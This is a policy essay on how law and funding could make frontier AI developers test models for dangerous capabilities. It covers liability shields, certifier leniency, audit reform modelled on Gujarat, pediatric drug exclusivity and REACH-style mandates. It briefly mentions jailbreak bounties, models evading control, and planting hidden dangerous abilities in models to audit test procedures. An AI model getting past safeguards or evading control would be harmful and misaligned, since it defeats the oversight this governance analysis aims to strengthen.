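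The bill would also require clear documentation of the product's limitations and how it can fail, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. It would not protect developers that acted recklessly or engaged in misconduct, and it excludes self-driving vehicles, as The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* notes. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

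Senator Cynthia Lummis's office says this is not blanket immunity because the professional remains responsible for the advice. This is a fair distinction from SB 3444, since a patient injured by a bad recommendation could still sue the doctor. But a doctor who reasonably relied on the product might not be negligent, and the patient would then recover nothing from anyone.

The bill would make little difference to dangerous-capability tests because it covers mistakes in professional work, while those tests concern what a criminal could do with a model or what the model might do by itself. The bill's conditions also concern what a developer publishes rather than how hard the developer looks for faults.

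### What following the European code is worth

The EU can lower fines for developers that follow its code of practice, but this doesn't limit victims' claims. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to take account of a developer's commitments under a code when deciding how much to fine it. The Commission has said it may treat those commitments as a mitigating factor. The Act doesn't specify a discount, so a developer can't calculate in advance how much signing would reduce a fine.

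The code may be more valuable for avoiding a fine in the first place, because the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep their promises. A developer that refuses to sign must show that it complies in some other way. Once harmonised standards exist, following one will create a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. This presumption is stronger than the code's present effect, but it still applies only between the developer and the regulator.

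People injured by a model can sue whether or not its developer signed the code. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a revised directive that makes producers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, expressly including software. Following the code might help a developer argue that its model wasn't defective, but it gives no immunity.

This approach fits the developer's incentives fairly well. The code requires testing, so a signatory can't earn credit just by publishing a policy. The reward is modest, though, because signing does not reduce a developer's exposure to lawsuits.

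### Why protection might be worth offering

Careful developers can't be sure that a court will recognise their care. Juries hear these cases after a disaster, when the danger looks obvious, and there is no settled view of what a competent test involves. With certification, a developer would know in advance what it had to do. Insurers could also set premiums more easily if they knew which claims a certified developer might face.

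A shield could also increase demand for auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes business groups calling AI auditing "virtually non-existent", without common procedures or enough resources for complex audits. Few firms will train specialists to do audits that developers don't have to buy. If certification could protect developers from large claims, they would have reason to pay for audits, and auditors would have reason to expand.

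Supporters of the original SB 813 also argued that private experts could update standards faster than a legislature. This argument applies well to frontier models, whose abilities can change considerably within a year. A certifier could add a test as soon as researchers discovered a new danger. The Attorney General could revoke the designation of a certifier whose methods had become obsolete.

The political argument for liability shields is that developers may accept closer scrutiny more readily if they gain something from it. In a news report reproduced by Senator Jerry McNerney's office in *In The News*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes a federal "liability standard" that would shield developers from most claims as the easiest proposal for the industry to unite behind.

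### Moral hazard and lenient certifiers

The main weakness of a certification defence is that it can remove a developer's financial incentive to fix hazards it discovers after the audit. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a certificate and then discovers the hazard. Without the defence, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will spend $30 million on the fix, because that saves it $400 million in compensation. With the defence, it owes no compensation either way, so the fix would only add $30 million to its costs.

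The certifier could withdraw the certificate, and the original SB 813 required certifiers to have a way to make developers disclose any risks the developers detected. But the certifier would depend on the developer to report new hazards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that companies using certified models would avoid looking for problems so that nobody could later accuse them of causing harm on purpose.

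Certifiers that compete for customers may also become lenient. A developer would prefer the certifier most likely to pass its model, and a pass becomes more valuable when it blocks lawsuits. The enacted SB 813 forbids auditors to accept a fee that depends on the result, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor may still worry about next year's contract. For example, if a yearly audit earns a firm $1 million in profit, and an honest but harsh report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 30%, the report costs the firm $600,000 in expected profit. BSA, a trade association for software companies, also complained in August 2026 that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for auditors.

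If a certifier misses a hazard, anyone the hazard injures loses their claim because of an audit they had no part in. A state could reduce this harm by requiring certified developers to buy insurance that pays victims, but the original SB 813 did not include such a requirement.

### The Treasury secretary's refusal

The Trump administration has rejected liability shields for developers. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* also quotes him as saying the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. He repeated the point on CNBC the following week, describing a shield as "good business for them, bad business for the American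 people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

Bessent seems to have overstated what developers wanted. FedScoop mentions a waiver that Dario Amodei wanted, but that waiver concerns competition law rather than claims by injured people. OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill, but it had disavowed the shield four months earlier.

His argument is sound for harms that victims can prove and developers can pay for. It is less convincing when victims need evidence that only a test could produce, or when the damage exceeds everything the developer owns. Refusing a shield doesn't solve either problem. Even so, his opposition makes a federal shield unlikely soon, although Congress could pass one without the Treasury's support.

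### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on audits comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The state limited how many factories an auditor could take on, but auditors still depended on their clients for future work.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

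Auditors chosen by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

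This is unusually strong evidence, because chance decided which factories got the new system. Better audits led to repairs as well as more honest reports. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. The factories also expected the regulator to act on bad results, and honest audits might achieve less where nobody acts on them.

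The original SB 813 would have risked the same problem that the trial in Gujarat corrected. Certifiers would have competed for developers' business, and developers would have gained more from a pass than any factory in Gujarat could. Illinois's compulsory audits carry some of the same risk, because developers there also hire their own auditors.

Copying the Gujarat system for AI would be difficult, though probably worth trying. A judgement that a model has crossed a threshold is harder to check than a pollution reading, which is a number that another engineer can verify within days. A second team could at least repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. Random assignment would also require enough qualified auditors, and at present there may be only a handful.

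### Medical devices that the government has approved

American manufacturers of high-risk medical devices already have a strong liability shield. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law blocked the family's state-law claims because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

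This shield comes with much more scrutiny than a published policy. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for this kind of approval. Devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an existing product get a much lighter review, and their manufacturers mostly don't get the protection. A manufacturer gets the shield by producing evidence of safety that the FDA judges to be good enough.

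Updates to approved devices have weakened that exchange. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 77 original FDA approvals and 5,829 supplements for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar devices between 1979 and 2012. Supplements let manufacturers change an approved device, often without new trials in patients. The FDA used a supplement to approve Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic withdrew it in 2007 because the wires could break. Federal courts largely dismissed the patients' claims, relying on *Riegel*, though Medtronic agreed in 2010 to pay up to $268 million to settle.

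Developers update their AI models often, so a certificate for one version could end up shielding them from liability for later versions with abilities that nobody had tested. Requiring a complete audit after every small change would be impractical, so the certifier would need a quick set of tests to decide when a model had changed enough to need a new audit.

There is little direct evidence on whether devices became less safe after *Riegel*. Counts of device failures depend on whether doctors and manufacturers report them, and the number of recalls depends partly on FDA policy. There is better evidence of moral hazard from malpractice law. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that after five states capped some malpractice damages, preventable complications in their hospitals gradually became more common relative to comparison states. This suggests that reducing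 liability, without eliminating it, can make even trained professionals less careful.

### Products for preventing terrorism

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their security products failed during a terrorist attack. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines whether the product works and whether the seller would offer it without liability protection. If the department approves the product, it sets how much insurance the seller must carry, and the seller's liability for an attack can't exceed that amount. Victims also can't obtain punitive damages.

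The department can give stronger protection to a product it has reviewed in more depth. The seller must carry out and submit safety and hazard analyses, and the department then decides whether the product will perform as intended and is safe to use. If it approves the product, courts presume that the seller has a complete defence, which a victim can overcome only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. The department can also protect promising products while they are still being tested, usually for no more than three years.

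Hundreds of products and services have qualified for limited liability, from screening equipment to stadium security. Companies will evidently give a government safety information in exchange for this protection. But these companies chose to apply, and some would have done the same analyses for their customers anyway.

No court seems to have ruled on the Act's main protections, because they apply only to an attack that the secretary of homeland security has declared an act of terrorism. The closest case followed the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, when a gunman in a hotel owned by MGM Resorts fired on a concert. MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, seeking a ruling that it wasn't liable. It relied on the Act because the concert's security contractor held an approval. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court had decided the question. Companies value these protections although courts haven't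 properly tested them, and their effect on victims remains largely unknown.

The insurance requirement is the Act's most useful feature for AI. It leaves victims a source of compensation, though the amount may be too small, and gives the insurer a reason to check the seller's work. The department also conducts the reviews itself, so sellers can't choose a lenient certifier. A similar scheme for frontier models would need a government body with enough experts to review the models quickly.

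### Ohio's defence for following a security standard

Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that suffers a data breach has an affirmative defence against tort claims alleging poor security if it had written and followed a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to conform to the new version, so the legal standard can change without new legislation.

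Ohio doesn't require an outside audit or registration. A business argues that it qualifies for the defence only after someone sues, and few published decisions appear to have depended on it. As a result, there is no reliable way to count the companies that improved their security because of the law. Texas's AI defence, which also refers to a recognised framework, may be as hard to evaluate.

Ohio's model suits cybersecurity better than dangerous-capability testing. Security frameworks contain fairly specific practices, such as controlling who can open a file, and a court can check whether a company followed them. AI frameworks mostly describe how to manage risks and leave the developer to decide which tests to run. A developer could nominally comply with an AI framework by running the same weak tests that SB 53 allows.

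### A shield limited to punitive damages

Connecticut's 2021 version of Ohio's law answers one of the main objections, because victims can still recover their actual losses. A business that follows a recognised security framework is protected only from punitive damages, and it loses that protection if it was grossly negligent.

The same limit could work for AI developers that test thoroughly and fix what they find. If a developer in the worked example expected to pay double for the remaining harm, protection from punitive damages would lower its threshold for testing from 0.56 to 0.36, and victims could still claim full compensation. A complete shield would lower the threshold to 0.16, but victims of the remaining harm would get nothing.

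The protection should depend on tests that an independent team could repeat, and it should end if the developer ignores a later warning. Regulators would also need to choose the auditors, or at least repeat some of their tests, because a developer can defeat the purpose of any of these shields by hiring a lax auditor.

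## Paying for tests, and requiring them

A limit on punitive damages makes a bad test result less expensive for a developer, but the developer still has to pay for the test. Someone else could pay for it, or the law could require the developer to run it whatever it costs.

In the worked example, the threshold for testing falls from 0.36 to 0.26 if the government pays for the $5 million test. A payment of $10 million, twice the cost of the test, would lower it to 0.16, as a full liability shield does. The shield costs the same on average, but victims bear that cost instead of taxpayers.

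A funder can pay developers for testing, for finding a problem or for fixing one. Paying for testing is simplest, but it also rewards bad tests. A developer paid $10 million for any test could run the $1 million weak test from the earlier example and keep the other $9 million.

Paying a developer for each hazard it finds makes a weak test less attractive, but it gets expensive. If the developer's chance of being liable without a test is 0.5, it would prefer the thorough test only if it earned at least $130 million per hazard. A payment that large might tempt it to leave a hazard in the model so that it could be paid for finding it. Paying for repairs comes closest to what the public wants, but the payer has to check that the repairs work.

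| Way of paying | What it pays for | Who pays | Known sums | How to collect without adding safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Effort | Taxpayers | About £66 million a year for the UK institute in 2025; up to $10 million for its US counterpart in 2024 | Lend the testers a restricted version, then advertise the government's test |
| Grants | Effort | Taxpayers, charities | Up to £200,000 each from a £5 million UK fund | Study an easy question that will produce a publication |
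| Prizes | A finding or a repair | Governments, charities | $29.5 million in one US cybersecurity contest | Build something that works only in the contest |
| Bounties | A finding | Developers | Up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2025 | Report one flaw as several |
| Tax relief | Effort | Taxpayers | 20% of qualifying research spending in the UK | Relabel ordinary product testing |
| Insurance discount | Passing the insurer's checks | Insurers | No public figures for frontier developers | Pass a checklist that omits the worst hazards |
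| Procurement preference | Meeting the buyer's conditions | Government buyers | Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each in 2025 | Test only the version the government buys |

### Government testing at public expense

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ testers whose pay doesn't depend on a model's release. A developer that gives them access to a model gets expert testing for free. But the developer may do less testing of its own, and public money adds no testing if it pays for tests the developer would have run anyway. CAISI's 2024 funding would have paid for only two tests at the price in the worked example.

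President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The order tells agencies to design classified tests to decide which models the arrangement covers, and the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the formal decision. It forbids agencies from requiring a licence. It also tells the White House budget office to look for existing grant money for detecting software vulnerabilities with AI, but sets no amount.

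The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what would happen if the 30 days ended before the government had finished its tests, or if the developer disputed the results. Since the arrangement is voluntary, the developer could apparently go ahead. The Brennan Center also doubts that the government has enough staff. The administration had cut a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for setting up the tests.

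The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Such pressure may persuade developers to give the government access to their models, but it also gives them a reason to avoid producing alarming results in their own tests.

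In August the White House said it would not publish the details of its testing framework. Semafor defended the decision, arguing that the science is immature and that the main benefit of testing is to give the government early notice of new cyber capabilities. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them. But that doesn't justify hiding how many attempts the testers made or whether they had a version of the model without safeguards. Outsiders can't judge a clean result without those facts.

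### Grants, prizes and bounties

Grants suit research on testing methods because every developer benefits from it. Funders usually pay before they know whether a method works, so researchers have some incentive to propose publishable projects that are unlikely to fail.

A prize can pay for repairs as well as findings. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest, ending in 2025, for systems that automatically find and fix software flaws, and it gave more points for working fixes than for findings. In the final, the teams found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43. The organisers could check a fix by attacking the repaired software. A similar prize for AI models would be harder to judge, because a dangerous ability that seems to have gone may return when someone words the request differently.

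Bounties usually pay only for success, so a developer can afford to let thousands of people try. But the participants mostly work with released models and earn money by getting past safeguards. They rarely measure what a model could do without safeguards, and their payment seldom depends on whether the developer repairs the flaw. Bounties also attract worthless submissions. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after people flooded them with useless AI-written reports.

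### Tax relief, insurance and government contracts

Tax relief would have little effect at ordinary rates. A 20% credit on the $5 million test saves the developer $1 million and lowers its threshold for testing from 0.36 to 0.34. Companies may also claim relief for work that doesn't qualify. The UK tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 18% of the cost of its research reliefs in 2021–22. The American research credit excludes routine testing for quality control, so a developer might be able to claim it for inventing a new test but not for running that test before every release.

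An insurer can check a developer's tests before it offers a discount, which is a big advantage over a tax office. But the discount can't exceed what the tests save the insurer. Suppose a policy covers $100 million of damage, and good testing cuts the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer saves $1 million a year on average, so its discount couldn't pay for a $5 million test each year. The insurer also has no financial reason to care about damage above the policy's limit, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would be above that limit.

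Government contracts could be worth far more to a developer if it trusts the government to apply the conditions consistently. The Brennan Center describes how the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. A developer has less reason to pay for tests to win contracts that it may lose over an unrelated dispute.

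### Paying drug companies to study children

Nobody has measured how much extra AI testing any of these payments would produce. American drug law provides better evidence. Since 1997, Congress has rewarded companies for studying their medicines in children, and since 2003 it has also required some of those studies.

Doctors often give children medicines that companies have tested only in adults. Children may need a different dose or have different side effects, and the medicine may not work for them. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data on children, but it could offer nothing in return, and few new studies followed.

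Under the 1997 law, the FDA sends a company a written request specifying the condition to be studied, the number and design of the studies, and the number of children. The company can decline. If it completes the studies as requested, it gets six more months before cheaper copies can compete with its drug. The extra protection covers sales to adults too, so it can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the company declines, the FDA can ask for a publicly supported study instead, and the company gets no reward, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested Government Approved*.

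By May 2008, companies had responded to the offer with more than 300 studies, which led to 148 changes to drug labels, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. The offer applied to the whole industry at once, so there is no comparison group. But the FDA had asked for similar studies without a reward three years before the offer and got almost none, so the reward probably caused much of the increase.

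### How much the companies earned

*Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) estimated what companies had earned on nine drugs. It used the companies' study reports to estimate the cost of each trial, and sales data to estimate the value of six more months without competition. The median net gain was $134 million, and the median cost of the studies was $12.3 million per request before tax. The table shows four of the nine drugs.

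| Condition studied | Cost of studies after tax ($ million) | Value of the extra six months ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 6.9 | 514.8 | 507.9 |
| Depression and anxiety | 34.7 | 277.2 | 242.4 |
| High blood pressure | 10.4 | 51.3 | 40.9 |
| Bacterial infection | 13.2 | 4.3 | −8.9 |

The reward depended on how well a drug sold, which had little to do with how much children needed the study or how much the study cost. The antibiotic's maker spent almost twice as much on studies as the reflux drug's maker, but lost money. Congress was then considering cutting the extra exclusivity from six months to three. Li and colleagues estimated that this would have left the reflux drug's maker with a gain of $250 million and increased the loss on the antibiotic.

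The typical gain is smaller than the gain from these nine drugs. Five of the nine had American sales above $1 billion a year, compared with 22% of all the drugs that companies submitted in the same period. Li and colleagues also left out some costs, such as the cost of developing a liquid form that children could swallow.

A later study by Michael Sinha and colleagues covered 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. The journalist Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, reports that companies spent $4.9 billion on 141 trials, and that 29 of the drugs were approved for a wider range of ages. Brennan gives the median cost as $36.4 million per trial, but that figure fits the total only if it is per drug. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* gives a median net gain of $176 million, with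 half of the gains between $47 million and $404 million. Sinha and colleagues suggested paying a fixed amount for each completed study, or funding the research directly.

### Paying for bad news

The company with the antidepressant ran eight trials. They failed to show that the drug worked in children, and its label got the FDA's strongest warning, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The company still earned the reward, because the FDA grants it for completed studies whatever they find. Li and colleagues did not estimate how much the warning reduced sales, so the true gain may have been well below $242 million. The studies companies ran for this reward supplied most of the data behind the FDA's warning on antidepressants.

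Companies will evidently produce damaging information about their own products if they are paid enough and are paid whatever the result. This is the most encouraging part of the evidence for AI testing, because AI developers also fear that test results will damage their products.

The reward does little to speed up the studies. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, examined four cancer drugs whose makers spent an average of $39 million on children's trials and took in an average of $309 million in extra revenue. The companies earned the reward 11 to 13 years after the FDA first approved the drugs. The extra six months come at the end of a drug's protected life, so a company gains little by hurrying. A reward that comes so late would be useless to a developer that may replace its AI model within a year.

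Because the FDA decides which studies to request, a company can't choose a convenient one and then demand the reward. Companies still influence the requests. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that 320 of the 394 requests the FDA had issued by August 2010 followed a proposal from the company. The FDA had received 610 proposals, so it evidently didn't approve all of them. But a company has little reason to propose studies of a drug with small sales, however many children take it.

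### The duty to study

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the FDA require studies of certain new drugs in children, usually for the condition the drug treats in adults. The FDA often approves the drug for adults first and sets a later deadline for the children's studies.

Drug companies miss most of the original deadlines for pediatric studies required by the FDA. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed drugs that the agency approved between 2011 and 2023. Of 222 required studies due by the end of 2024, companies had finished 55%, including 24% by the original deadline. More than half of the studies had received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years.

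Studies of how a child's body absorbs and processes a drug were much more likely to be finished than studies of whether the drug works, which are usually larger and harder. Labels also took longer to change when a study showed a lack of safety or benefit, an average of 8.3 years after the drug's approval, compared with 5.7 years when a study supported use in children. McGonigle and colleagues could not determine the reasons for delays, though some were probably legitimate, such as difficulty finding enough sick children.

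The FDA has little power to punish a company for finishing a required pediatric study late. It can send a public letter, but only after the company has missed its final deadline (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025, *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*). The law doesn't allow it to withdraw a drug's approval over a late study. By the deadline, the company is already selling the drug to adults, so finishing the study adds to its costs and may reduce its sales.

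European law also requires studies in children, and *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* found similar delays there. After a median of seven years, companies had completed 38% of the required studies. Studies that companies planned to finish after a drug's approval were 89% less likely to be complete than those they planned to finish before it. Part of the difference arises because companies put off the harder studies more often, but a regulator has the most influence while a company is still waiting for permission to sell.

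This evidence is not enough to conclude that rewards work and duties don't, because researchers usually count only drugs that have earned the reward, which leaves out companies that declined or failed to finish. The two laws also overlap. Of 273 studies that companies completed between September 2007 and June 2010, 51 counted only towards the reward, 151 only towards the duty and 71 towards both. The law therefore already required more than half of the studies that counted towards the reward, and companies may have earned large sums for some of that work.

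### A testing reward for AI

A version for frontier models should pay a fixed price for each test, so that the money doesn't go mainly to whichever company sells most. CAISI could write the request, which would name the threat, require testing a version of the model without safeguards, set a minimum number of attempts, and list the records the developer must hand over. The developer would be paid for completing the test properly before release, whatever the result.

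CAISI might want to test whether a model can help with an unusual biological agent. Developers have little commercial reason to run such a test, and no framework mentions it. If the government paid five developers $10 million each to run a test that cost them $5 million, it would spend $50 million. That is far more than CAISI's early budget but less than many drug companies gained from studying a single medicine. CAISI would need to choose some tests itself, because developers asked to propose tests would probably suggest ones they expected to pass.

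The reward would not persuade a developer to run a test if it expects that a bad result would delay an important release by months. The antidepressant maker that Li and colleagues describe could keep selling its drug to adults after the bad result. A frontier developer might have to withhold its entire model, and few governments would pay enough to cover that loss. A public fallback would also be harder to arrange than it is for medicines, because researchers can buy a medicine that is already on sale, but only the developer can supply a model without its safeguards.

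### The proposals of late 2026

On 9 September, OpenAI called for compulsory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress for common testing and independent-assessment requirements that apply to a handful of leading developers. OpenAI also wants developers to pass an evaluation of a model's behaviour before deploying it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The company had set out much of this in June in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), which proposes making CAISI the main federal body for frontier safety.

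The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the organisations that would do the assessing. This is a serious gap, because a requirement to test means very little until those details are settled.

Anthropic's draft bill became public on 16 October. It would require developers to test their models, publish the results and hire evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than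 $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to CFO Dive, that bill would let the Commerce Department itself restrict a model after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues write that Representative Trahan's rewrite would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

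Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the government to do the testing. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA pre-release access to covered models and information about their own safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. An administration that disliked the law could therefore weaken it by understaffing the review team.

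None of these proposals is likely to become law before the current Congress ends. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing. Her party will control the Senate from January, so her views may matter more than any of the pending bills.

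### Who would specify the test

Congress could write the test into a statute, but the test would probably be out of date within a year or two. Developers could write their own tests, as they do under the state laws, but the weakest developers would promise the least. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill is only a partial improvement. It would require every developer to test four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those three worse (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would still choose the methods. An outside evaluator would then publish its opinion of their analysis, including any disagreements.

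An agency that can issue and revise detailed requests, as the FDA does, seems the best choice. It could publish a minimum set of tests for each area and add private tasks that developers can't prepare for. The agency would need expert staff, and it would sometimes demand a useless test or miss a new danger. Outside evaluators and the developer's own researchers should therefore be able to propose more tests.

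### Catching minimal compliance

A developer that must test can still run a weak test and write a respectable report about it.

A regulator could check a developer's testing procedure on models whose abilities it already knows. It would commission ten models, each secretly trained to have a different dangerous ability that appears only under careful testing, and ask the developer's team to examine them. A procedure that finds nine in ten such abilities would find at least seven of the ten about 99% of the time. A procedure that finds one in five would find that many less than 0.1% of the time. Planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a pass would not prove that the developer's real tests were good, though a failure would be strong evidence that they weren't.

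Under Anthropic's framework, the regulator could also act if an evaluator lacked the time or access to do a proper job. Agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, with payment from a common industry fund, to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. These ideas closely resemble the reforms that made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat. The draft bill, as reported, lets developers pay evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, which is a much weaker safeguard.

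Penalties also have to exceed what a developer saves by skimping on testing. Anthropic proposes fines that grow with global revenue and with repeated violations. Refusing permission to release an untested model would be even more effective, judging by how drug companies put off studies in children once their drugs were on sale.

### No data, no market

The EU has applied that approach to chemicals since 2007, under a regulation called REACH. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit safety data. Under an article headed "No data, no market", the company can't legally make or sell the substance in the EU without registering it.

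REACH addresses Wagner's complaint about ignorance. A company with no data can't sell its chemicals, so it can't just wait for victims to prove their case. Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by 2018, the last deadline for chemicals already in use. Many of the files contained older studies, so the number of registrations doesn't show how many new tests were done, but companies had to find gaps in their data and propose how to fill them.

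The regulation also deals with competitors that want to benefit from a test without paying for it. Companies that register the same substance generally have to submit data together, share the results of animal tests and divide the cost. Frontier developers could similarly share the cost of designing a test, although each would have to run it on its own model.

Companies can submit incomplete safety data even when registration is compulsory. In 2018 the agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it examined in detail. It had picked many of them because it suspected gaps, so the rate for all registrations was probably lower. Companies often argued that they could skip a test because a similar chemical had already passed it, and the agency often found the argument inadequate. AI developers could likewise argue that a new model is too similar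 to the last one to need full testing.

REACH is easier to enforce than an AI rule would be, because laboratories follow standard methods for most chemical tests and a chemical stays the same after registration. Model testers have few agreed methods, and a developer can change a model or the tools around it every week. The amount of data REACH requires also rises with the quantity sold, which is easy to measure. Computing power, the closest equivalent for AI, is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A "no test, no release" rule could start with a few well-understood tests for the most capable models and let the regulator add more as methods improve.

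### Whether required tests still need protection

A developer that must run a test doesn't need a legal reward for deciding to run it. A privilege or liability shield for required tests would mostly take evidence and compensation away from victims. Anthropic accepts this in its framework, even though it would benefit from such protection. The framework states that compliance with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability.

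Some legal protection would still be useful if testing were required. Testers would need permission for any required test that the criminal law forbids, and evaluators would need protection from developers' lawsuits. A developer that exceeds the minimum, running 1,000 test attempts when the rule requires 100, may find a danger that it could lawfully have missed, and it will worry about how a regulator or jury will treat the result. Confidential reporting and lower penalties would therefore do the most good if they applied only to the extra 900 attempts, and ordinary law applied to the required 100.
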